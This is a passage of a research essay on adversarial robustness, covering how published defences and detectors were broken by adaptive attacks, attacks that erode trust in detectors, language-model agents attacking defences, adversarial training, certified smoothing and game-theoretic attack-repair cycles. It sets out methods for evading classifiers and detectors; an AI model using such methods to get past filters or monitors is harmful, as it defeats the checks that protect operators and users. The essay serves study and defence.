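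*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. An improved form of PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 79.7%, which looks like near-perfect robustness. The same method with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores reduced it to 41.2%.

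Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-randomised defences from recent papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. The remaining result differed by 0.03 points from the published figure, which came from an attack that needed much more computation. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised defences. Accuracy was lower than reported for all nine, and by more than ten points for seven.

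Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it soon became routine. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models that lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of its accuracy. The second figure is necessary because an attack with fixed settings becomes a static attack once defenders can design around it.

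### Thirteen defences, most of them already tested adaptively

Researchers responded to these failures by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The team attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks, but the team reduced every defence's accuracy to substantially below the claimed level. The inventors all agreed that the attacks worked, except for one group that didn't reply.

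One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer of an ordinary network passes on all its positive values, but this defence keeps only the largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The version with the best reported results keeps a tenth of them. A tiny change to the image can change which values are largest, so the output jumps. On CIFAR-10, the inventors reported a robust accuracy of 13.1% without adversarial training and 50.0% with it.

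Tramèr and colleagues first read the defence's original tests. Its inventors had run gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without repeating them from new starting points. They had also tried images that fooled a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack, but they hadn't tried attacks that query the defended network itself. Tramèr's team then ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down without improving, and the attack seemed to find errors only by chance.

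A plot of the loss around one image showed why. As the image changed by just 0.1%, the loss alternated between nearly flat stretches and sudden jumps, so the gradient at any point described only the small flat piece around it. But the jumps followed an overall trend, which the team recovered by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the plain version and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone does far better than that, so the added defence had made the network less robust.

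AutoAttack would have exposed part of this problem. Croce and Hein ran it on a k-winners-take-all network and lowered the accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%, with most of the drop coming from the gradient-free attack. To find the remaining errors, people had to study how this particular defence fails, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

Another defence combined many networks so that the answers of some could correct the errors of others. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel could change by 0.5. A change that large lets an attacker turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give that grey image a single label, so its accuracy against this attack can't exceed 10% on ten equally common classes. The designers missed this warning sign and took the drop in accuracy as evidence against masking. Their code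 contained an unstable chain of exponentials and logarithms that ruined the gradient. Once Tramèr and colleagues removed it and improved the attack, accuracy at a change of 0.031 fell from a claimed 57% to under 5%.

The thirteen also included a detector from *The Odds are Odd*. It adds random noise to an image and checks how far the class scores shift, on the assumption that altered images are more sensitive to noise than natural ones. The paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. The assumption holds for the usual attacks, which make images that the classifier either barely misreads or misreads with unusual confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a natural image from another class and searched for an altered image with the same class scores. The detector caught at most 17% of these. When the search also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, though it still flagged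 some natural images by mistake.

### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that noticing an alteration is, in one respect, nearly as hard as classifying the altered image correctly, although people who build detectors often assume it is easier. The proof concerns classifiers that can also reject an input. Such a classifier is robust at distance ε for an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects. One can use it to build a classifier that never deliberately rejects an input and is robust at distance ε/2.

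Suppose the attacker has moved x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original model on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search every image within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it doesn't reject, and output the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the model accepts x. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the model gives no wrong labels within that distance, so the output is correct. The same argument shows that a code that can detect some number of errors in a message can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a robust classifier at ε/2 yields a robust detector at ε, though that detector may reject more unaltered images.

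The theorem lets a reader compare claims about detectors with the longer record on classifiers. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, estimating each one's robust accuracy as at least 100% minus its false positive rate, miss rate and ordinary error rate. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a Euclidean distance of 4. If that figure was right, the theorem implied that a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2 could exist. The best known classifier at the time had 10%. In 12 of the 14 cases, the claim implied a classifier well beyond the best then known, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough.

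This doesn't prove that the 12 claims were false. The second step of the construction searches a huge space of images, which isn't feasible in practice, so a good detector might exist even if every practical classifier remained weak. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely because data, not computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did, but he concedes that nobody knows for certain. Passing the check doesn't make a claim credible either. The detector from *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two that passed, but an adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

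The theorem also leaves detectors an advantage, since they can cover twice the distance that classifiers can. It applies only when the size of a change is measured by a distance for which two changes in a row never total more than the sum of their sizes. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for stickers placed on an image doesn't meet this condition. There is also no agreed distance for rewordings that keep a request's meaning, so the result doesn't carry over directly to detectors of harmful text.

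### Attacks on a detector's credibility

An attacker may also target the detector instead of the classifier it protects. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes such an attack on detectors of manipulated text. In tests on four datasets, the attack lowered detection by an average of 60, 39 and 37 percentage points on three detectors, while the text classifiers' accuracy stayed the same or improved.

This attack does not make the classifier give wrong labels, so a test that counts only wrong labels would miss it. It instead damages trust in the detector. Someone who keeps seeing the detector fail while the classifier is right has reason to ignore it, and might then miss a later attack on the classifier. The evidence covers only three detectors, and most of the classifiers had similar designs, so other combinations may hold up better.

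### Were the evaluations merely careless?

Much of this record looks like the result of poor testing. Inventors stopped their attacks after a few steps, ran several nearly identical attacks, or never tailored one to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences with well-known techniques, and they describe the problem as "methodological rather than technical". If they are right, a carefully tested defence might hold.

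The two defences in the 2018 study that didn't mask gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't invalidate the claims for either. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy under attack of the best-known version of adversarial training only slightly, from a reported 47% to 44%. The inventors of these defences had claimed modest figures from the start. Most of the other defences added little or no protection when tested carefully. Tramèr and colleagues could bring most of the thirteen they tested down to the accuracy of a baseline model without the defence. Carelessness explains why the published claims were too strong, but better testing would not have made those defences work.

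Testing practice improved a great deal between 2017 and 2020, but defences kept failing. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could end up with a poor evaluation. The team that attacked the thirteen defences chose them to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so "thirteen out of thirteen" is not an estimate of the failure rate for all defences. But the team chose them before knowing how the attacks would turn out, and reported every result.

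Selection probably explains much of why published defences keep failing, even when researchers are careful. A new design can raise its measured robust accuracy by removing errors or by making the attack fail to find them, and the second is usually easier. A researcher who publishes the best-scoring design will therefore tend to publish one whose errors the attack misses, much like a developer who picks a detector by its results on known attacks.

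The record is weaker evidence about attackers with few resources. The attack on k-winners-take-all computed about two million gradients for each image, which is practical with a copy of the network but not when every query must go to a service that closes suspicious accounts. Athalye and colleagues argue against limiting the attacker's computing power in a threat model, because a defence isn't more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. They are right about attacks on a private copy, but the number of queries matters when attackers can reach a detector only through its operator, and most of these studies didn't set out to measure it.

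### Automated agents as attackers

If every defence needs its own attack, the supply of skilled attackers limits how many defences anyone can test. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break defences without human help. The benchmark contains defences against altered images, some written like homework exercises and others in the code of real research projects. A strong agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real defences but only 54% of the exercises, so results on exercises were a poor guide to results on real code.

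These figures describe agents from March 2025, so they are better read as a lower bound on what later agents can do than as an estimate. Even an agent that breaks one real defence in five is useful for screening. When it succeeds, it produces altered images that anyone can check, and the inventor learns of the failure before publication, though any defence it fails to break still has to be tested by a human attacker.

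## How much robustness training and proofs can give

Adversarial training held up better than most other defences when researchers retested them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form by writing the developer's aim as a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that most increases the network's loss on a given image. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss small. If it were small for every image, no allowed attack could succeed.

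### One step of adversarial training

Neither problem has an exact solution for a neural network, so training alternates between rough solutions to both. On CIFAR-10, where S allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 (about 0.031), one step goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the permitted distance. Then run the gradient attack PGD against the network as it currently stands, for seven steps of size 2/255. This gives a change δ for each image.
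3. Compute how the loss on the altered images depends on the parameters, ∇L(θ, x + δ, y), this time holding the images fixed.
4. Update the parameters slightly to lower that loss, then discard the altered images.

The next batch faces a slightly different network, so the attack starts again from nothing.

Step 3 treats δ as a constant, although the worst change depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and δ is the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds here, but Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss fell steadily anyway, and they relied on that. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that it nearly always ended at about the same loss. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any other attack that uses only gradients.

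A CIFAR-10 network trained for robustness classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. It got 50.0% right under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step version. Small networks trained for robustness couldn't learn the task and gave every image the same label.

### Why a fixed stock of attacks fails

Attacking the network once and training on the stored altered images takes much less computation than repeating the attack during training, but the stored images are the worst cases only for the old parameters. Training on them can fix the network's answers at those points while leaving errors elsewhere within the permitted distance. With whole-number pixel levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings within 8/255 of the original, so one image has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions,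 only one of which is stored.

The network may also learn to recognise the attack. Mądry and colleagues saw this with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step in the direction of the gradient. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the input, so the change contains information about the label that a network can learn to use. Networks trained on large FGSM changes did well against FGSM but had no robustness to PGD.

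Recomputing the attack at every step is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because those FGSM attacks were recomputed at every step and the training still failed. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows how abruptly training on weak attacks fails as the allowed change to the image grows. FGSM training left 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, but 0.00% at 12/255. At 16/255 the network still classified 75% of unaltered images correctly, so a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have noticed nothing wrong. Mądry and colleagues explain that small changes are easier because the loss is nearly linear over a short distance, so one step finds nearly the same point as many.

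### Robustness to other kinds of change

Adversarial training protects a network against the kinds of changes used in training, but the protection may not extend to other kinds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested networks trained against small changes to every pixel. Its attacks changed at most 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels, and one network's accuracy fell to about 5%.

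*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that this trade-off is unavoidable in a simple setting. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that usually matches the label, and many weak features that are each very slightly correlated with the label. For illustration, let the strong feature be right 95% of the time, and let there be 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features then has a mean of 200 in that direction and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

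| The classifier uses | Error without an attack | Error if every feature may change by 0.04 | Error if the changes may total 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| The sum of the weak features | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% |

Changing each feature by 0.04 barely affects the strong feature, but the changes add up to 400 across the 10,000 weak features and reverse their sum. An attacker limited to a total change of 2 can instead flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, though this is too little to move the sum much. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can do better than a coin toss, which has a 50% error rate, when its error is averaged across these two attacks.

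Results on real images are less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on whichever of several attacks was most effective on each image. These networks usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against a single attack. The exception was on MNIST's handwritten digits, where a network trained on three kinds of change reached only 52% accuracy against attacks that don't use gradients. Training had led it to mask its gradients for two of the three kinds. That result casts doubt on the conjecture about PGD, and also on Mądry and colleagues' earlier observation that their digit network resisted a kind of change not used in training.

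Listing more kinds of change doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can combine them. Tramèr and Boneh found that a little pixel noise together with a small rotation did more damage than the full amount of either alone. The accuracies they report may be too high. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which proposes another way to train against several kinds of change, points out that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks from new random points, which could have lowered those accuracies.

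### Robust overfitting

Ordinary neural networks can usually train for a long time without getting worse on new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial training past a certain point keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, stopping early cut the error under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, the original PGD method did as well as the best methods of the day, so this change alone could have produced much of the apparent progress since 2017.

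Recent networks still resist attacks much better on training images than on test images. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) report in *MeanSparse* that a leading network classified 93.4% of its training images correctly under a gradient attack, but only 73.9% of test images. Without an attack, the figures were 99.2% and 93.3%. This gap is a reason for anyone who trains a detector on known attacks to measure its robustness on harmful inputs left out of training, with new attacks on each.

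### The best results on CIFAR-10

RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*) is a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set a record of 73.71% for changes of up to 8/255. Amini and colleagues then modified the same network and reached 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 defended networks with undefended ones, still lists 75.28% as the best result.

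| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best on RobustBench in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues | 93.63% | 75.28% |

The last row calls for some caution because its method masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They kept the trained parameters and added an operation that replaces any internal value close to its average with that average, so the gradient is zero within that range. They report that attacks not using gradients also did worse against the modified network, and that an adaptive attack lowered its accuracy only slightly. This is better evidence than most gradient-masking defences had, but 73.71% is the safer figure.

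Robustness training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The best undefended network in Bunzel's comparison classifies 99.5% of these images correctly, so the record network makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on them. Part of that difference comes from the networks' designs. When Bunzel compared each defended CIFAR-10 network with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points instead of 12.

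If a detector becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs, it may produce more false positives, which the operator has to deal with every day, whether or not anyone attacks.

### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on as many as 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the kind used for language models:

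L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The constants A, B, α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they become. A fuller version adjusts B and E for the quality of the synthetic images. It predicted the results for two sets of images that the team had left out of the fit.

The formula also helped them find better settings. Earlier record networks had been too large for their amount of data, and a network less than a third the size of the previous record-holder beat it by about one point with the same amount of computation. But the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024, compared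 with a little over 10²¹ operations for the record network. The details of this forecast deserve little trust, because it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude and assumes today's training method and one family of networks. Even so, scale alone looks unlikely to solve the problem.

To see what the last 10% consisted of, the team examined the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong after AutoAttack altered them. Three people and GPT-4 classified these images. The people were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would also have been right on the 7,371 images that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the formula's limit. The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because the picture no longer clearly matched its label. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most of the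 people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

Some of the attacker's "successes" on this benchmark therefore change what the image shows, just as a rewritten message can pass a filter because it is no longer spam. The human figure is weak evidence because all three people were members of the research team and the attack targeted the network, not them. The 90% therefore doesn't measure how well people would do against images optimised to fool people. The close match with the formula may be partly luck.

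### Certificates from random noise

A failed attack never proves that a classifier is robust. A certificate does, within a stated distance. The best-known way to get one for a large network is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put in its usual form. Take any classifier, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and record the answer. Do this many times and output the most common answer. If that answer has probability pA under the noise and the runner-up has probability pB, no change with a Euclidean length below

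R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the output. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is about 0.64.

The proof bounds how much a shift can change the class probabilities. An attacker who moves the image by a distance r moves the centre of the noise by r, so the distributions of noisy copies before and after the shift still largely overlap. Of all the regions that have probability pA under the original noise, the one that loses the most probability from the shift is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Its probability drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). By the same reasoning, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). R is the distance at which these two probabilities are equal, which in this example happens at 50%. The argument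 doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so a cleverer attack can't break it.

The guarantee is still narrow. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so a radius of 0.64 covers uniform changes of just under 3/255. Raising σ would increase the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but more noise makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers pA. The radius is also limited by the number of samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, one can say with 99.9% confidence only that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius rises to 1.9, but this takes a hundred times as much computation. A certificate guarantees only that the answer won't change within the radius, and that answer may be wrong.

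### Why meaning has no radius

Smoothing doesn't require images or normally distributed noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies it to corrupted training labels and sets out a general form that also covers discrete data. This form needs a way to add random noise and a distance that measures how much a change to the input shifts the noisy versions. Text can meet both conditions. A developer could randomly replace words with synonyms from a fixed list and certify that no three substitutions from that list change a detector's output.

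That certificate would cover three substitutions, but the operator cares about every way to make the same request. Edit distance is a poor guide to meaning, since deleting one word, "not", from "do not take these pills together" reverses the advice, which would survive a translation into Finnish that changed every word. A radius large enough to include the translation would also include nearly every other text of that length, including harmless ones, and no useful detector can give them all the same answer.

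A developer might instead measure distance with a language model that places texts of similar meaning close together, but that model is another trained proxy with its own errors. An attacker can look for a rewording that means the same to a person but that the model places far from the original, where the certificate doesn't cover it. Nobody has the exact and correct definition of "same meaning" that a proof about meaning would need.

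### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

Some mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that no amount of training could remove these errors, because of the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, made the argument for a toy problem in which a classifier must tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. It runs as follows:

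1. The inputs spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions.
2. The classifier gets a small but non-zero share of them wrong.
3. Among all regions that cover a given share of a sphere, a cap (the piece that a flat cut removes) is the one that stays farthest from the other points. This is the isoperimetric inequality for spheres.
4. In many dimensions, even a small cap lies close to most of the sphere.
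5. So most points lie close to an error, however the errors are arranged.

On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a typical point is about 0.04 from a cap that covers 1% of the surface, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Shrinking the cap to one millionth of the surface increases the distance to only about 0.09. If the cap represents the inputs a model gets wrong, a developer who cut the error rate ten-thousandfold would force the attacker to make changes only about twice as large.

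*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of images wrong when noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to every value. Then at least half of the noisy images lie within a distance of 0.23 of an image it gets wrong, although the noise itself has a length of about 5.5. This explains how a network can classify most images correctly under heavy random noise and still fail when an attacker makes a much smaller change.

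The spheres argument is weakest in its second premise. A perfect classifier for the spheres exists, since it only has to measure a point's distance from the centre. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect one from a modest amount of data, and *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that an ideal model with the right symmetry built in would have no adversarial examples on the spheres. The spheres result implies that small error rates are dangerous, but not that errors are unavoidable.

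Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, avoid that objection with an argument that applies even to perfect classifiers. As *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises it, the argument assumes that inputs lie in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1, and that no class is too concentrated in any part of the cube. A classifier must assign at least one class no more than half the cube, which leaves at least half for the other classes. Any region that fills half the cube is within a distance of 1 of all but about 0.6% of the rest, even though opposite corners in 3,072 dimensions are 55 apart. So if images of the smaller class are spread fairly evenly, nearly all of them are close to a point that the classifier labels differently.

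The bound depends on the class being spread "fairly evenly". Let U be the greatest density of the class relative to an even spread. The share of its images that can escape is at most U times 0.6%, so the bound is useful only if U is small. If a class kept each of its images' 3,072 values within half the possible range, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, and the bound would be useless for small changes. Photographs of cats occupy a far smaller part of the cube than that. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* cites a proof that adversarial examples are avoidable when classes are concentrated enough. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that this whole line of work, including their own theorem, uses distributions much simpler than real data.

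Human vision is the other main reason for doubt. People see the same images, with the same number of dimensions, but the changes that fool ordinary networks don't fool them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure this difference. They repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as a cat with at least 90% confidence. These images mostly looked like static and varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. Across 18 networks, the images varied in fewer directions for the more robust networks, but still in about 250 for the best one.

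This fits the view that the fault lies in what networks learn and not in geometry alone. It is a correlation, though, and the human side of the comparison comes from photographs, not from every image that a person would call a cat. The argument from human vision also has a gap. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's brain, so nobody knows how people would fare against an attacker with full access. People are clearly much harder to fool than current networks, but Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes did fool them, either when they had little time to look or when the attacker had optimised the changes against a robust network.

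### Small changes and real attackers

Nearly all of these results assume an attacker who receives an image and may change it only slightly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) objected that most papers on defences study "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". It asked anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of a real attacker bound by those rules.

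Few attackers on detectors have to stay close to an original input. A spammer, for example, can write any message that sells the product. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, describes how such an attacker could use a more accurate model to find a detector's errors. Suppose the detector is right 99% of the time, and the attacker's model is right 99.9% of the time and makes unrelated errors. The attacker looks for inputs on which the two disagree, and in about ten out of eleven of those cases the detector is wrong. A commenter on the essay replied that such inputs needn't be near any normal one and so aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. That is true, but harmful messages that get past the detector are the same problem for its operator however far they are from normal ones.

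Small changes are still worth studying because they are easy to define and usually leave the correct answer unchanged, so researchers can compare defences without arguing over each image. RobustBench also lists uses outside security, such as making networks easier to interpret. A few real attackers face limits similar to those in these tests. For example, someone who wants to repost a particular banned photograph has to keep it recognisable, but can still crop it, mirror it or add a border, and each of those edits changes pixels by far more than 8/255.

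## Whether repeated attack and repair settles down

Game theory gives some idea of where repeated attack and repair can end, and several teams have run the cycle for three to twenty rounds.

A best response is the choice that does best against a given choice by the other side. A pure equilibrium is a pair of fixed choices, each a best response to the other, so neither side would change after seeing the other's choice. In a mixed equilibrium, each side chooses at random with set probabilities, and neither can do better on average by changing its own probabilities. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, though it may be mixed.

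### A game with five ways to evade

Suppose a spammer can disguise a message in five ways, A to E, such as misspelling words or putting the text inside an image. The filter needs a separate rule for each disguise, and each rule flags 0.3% of legitimate mail. The operator tolerates a false positive rate of up to 1%, so the filter can use only three rules. A message gets through if no rule covers its disguise.

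An operator might always add a rule for the form that has just worked and drop the oldest rule to stay within the budget:

| Round | Forms the filter covers | Spammer's best response | Spam that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | D | 100% |
| 2 | B, C, D | E | 100% |
| 3 | C, D, E | A | 100% |
| 4 | D, E, A | B | 100% |
| 5 | E, A, B | C | 100% |
| 6 | A, B, C | D | 100% |

Every repair stops the attack that prompted it, but all the spam still gets through in every round. The filter blocks form A in round 1 but lets it through in round 3, and by round 6 the filter has its original rules again. The game has no pure equilibrium because any three rules leave two forms open, and once the spammer settles on one of those, the operator wants to change the rules to block it.

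The operator does better by drawing three rules at random for each message, with all ten combinations equally likely. The filter then catches each form with probability 3/5, so on average 40% of the spam gets through whichever form the spammer uses. A spammer who picks among the five forms with equal probability also gets 40% through on average, whichever three rules the operator uses. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so these two strategies form a mixed equilibrium.

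With n forms and room for k rules, the evasion rate settles at 1 − k/n. A sixth form therefore raises it from 40% to 50%. To bring it back to 40%, the operator would need an average of 3.6 rules and would have to accept a false positive rate of about 1.1%.

Moving second is a big advantage when choices are fixed, because a spammer who sees the filter gets everything through and an operator who sees the form of the spam blocks everything. When both sides choose at random, the evasion rate is 40% whoever moves second, because knowing the other side's probabilities doesn't reveal its actual choice.

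Randomness helps much less if the spammer can retry. If the operator draws new rules for each attempt, the spammer has a 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, chance of getting through at least once in three attempts. If the operator draws once and keeps the rules for a week, a spammer who tries a different form each time gets through within three attempts 90% of the time, and always by the fourth.

Some forms may also be worth less to the spammer. If a message in form E sells half as much as one in any other form, the operator should cover E a third of the time and each other form two thirds of the time. The spammer's average return then falls from 40% to 33% of what unfiltered spam would earn.

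The game is set up so that covering a new form always adds false positives and the spammer's list of forms is fixed. If better training let the filter cover new forms without flagging more legitimate mail, it could eventually block all five. If the spammer kept inventing forms, evasion would rise again.

### What the theory proves for classifiers

A real classifier has infinitely many possible settings, so Nash's theorem doesn't apply directly. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied a game in which the defender picks a two-class classifier and the attacker may move each input by up to a set distance. They proved that this game has no pure equilibrium if the attacker incurs even a small penalty, either for each input moved or for how far it is moved. Without a penalty, there can be a trivial equilibrium in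 which the attacker pushes every input toward the boundary between the classes, even when this doesn't help, and the defender can do nothing about it.

In spam filtering, for example, disguising spam takes effort, so an attacker disguises only the messages close enough to the filter's boundary to cross it. This leaves only legitimate mail in a strip on the spam side, and the filter's best response is to treat that strip as legitimate. But then the spam that used to be there would get through without any disguise, so the attacker should change the attack to avoid the unnecessary effort.

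Pinot and colleagues conclude that no deterministic classifier can be robust to every attack, and that adversarial training will never give a perfect defence. Under their theorem, one side can always improve, but the improvement may be very small. A detector whose robust accuracy moved between 99.0% and 99.1% forever would also have no pure equilibrium, yet it would be good enough for most operators.

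The theorem also implies that an attack designed to work on any classifier is always strictly worse than one tailored to the classifier in use. This is a theoretical reason for adaptive testing, in addition to the practical reasons from the record of broken defences.

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues proved that when both sides can randomise, the lowest error the defender can guarantee equals the highest error the attacker can guarantee without seeing the classifier. Moving second therefore gives no advantage, as in the five-form game. The proof assumes that the attacker stays within a fixed distance and doesn't change the true label, and that the loss is bounded, never negative and meets a mild continuity condition. Under these assumptions, strategies arbitrarily close to an equilibrium always exist, but an exact equilibrium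 needs further conditions. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the result to a slightly different game.

Meunier and colleagues illustrate this with inputs on a line. One class lies at 0 and the other is split evenly between −1 and 1, and the attacker can move any input by up to 1. Each of the two available classifiers recognises the split class on only one side, so it misclassifies 25% of inputs without an attack and 100% under attack. Choosing between the classifiers by coin toss lowers the error under attack to 75%. If the attacker always moves the inputs at 0 in the same direction, the defender can cut the error to 50%. The attacker can keep it at 75% by choosing that direction by coin toss. The 75% figure depends on having only these two classifiers, since one that gave every input the same label would be wrong just half the time.

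Both teams tried mixtures of networks on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255. Pinot and colleagues combined an adversarially trained network with a second one trained on attacks against the first. Under an adaptive attack, the mixture classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for an adversarially trained network alone. On unaltered images, it scored 80%, compared with 83%. Meunier and colleagues gained a little over 1% with mixtures of two to four networks, which took four to twelve times as long to train. Given Croce and Hein's results for other randomised defences, the larger gain needs to be tested with independent attacks before anyone relies on it.

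*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) makes the problem finite again by listing known attacks and defences in a table, so standard linear programming can solve it. This is the five-form game with real entries, and its solution is likewise the best mixture of defences only against the listed attacks. Adding a new attack can never leave the attacker worse off.

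### Cycling, progress and convergence

Repeated attack and repair can have three outcomes that look alike over a few rounds:

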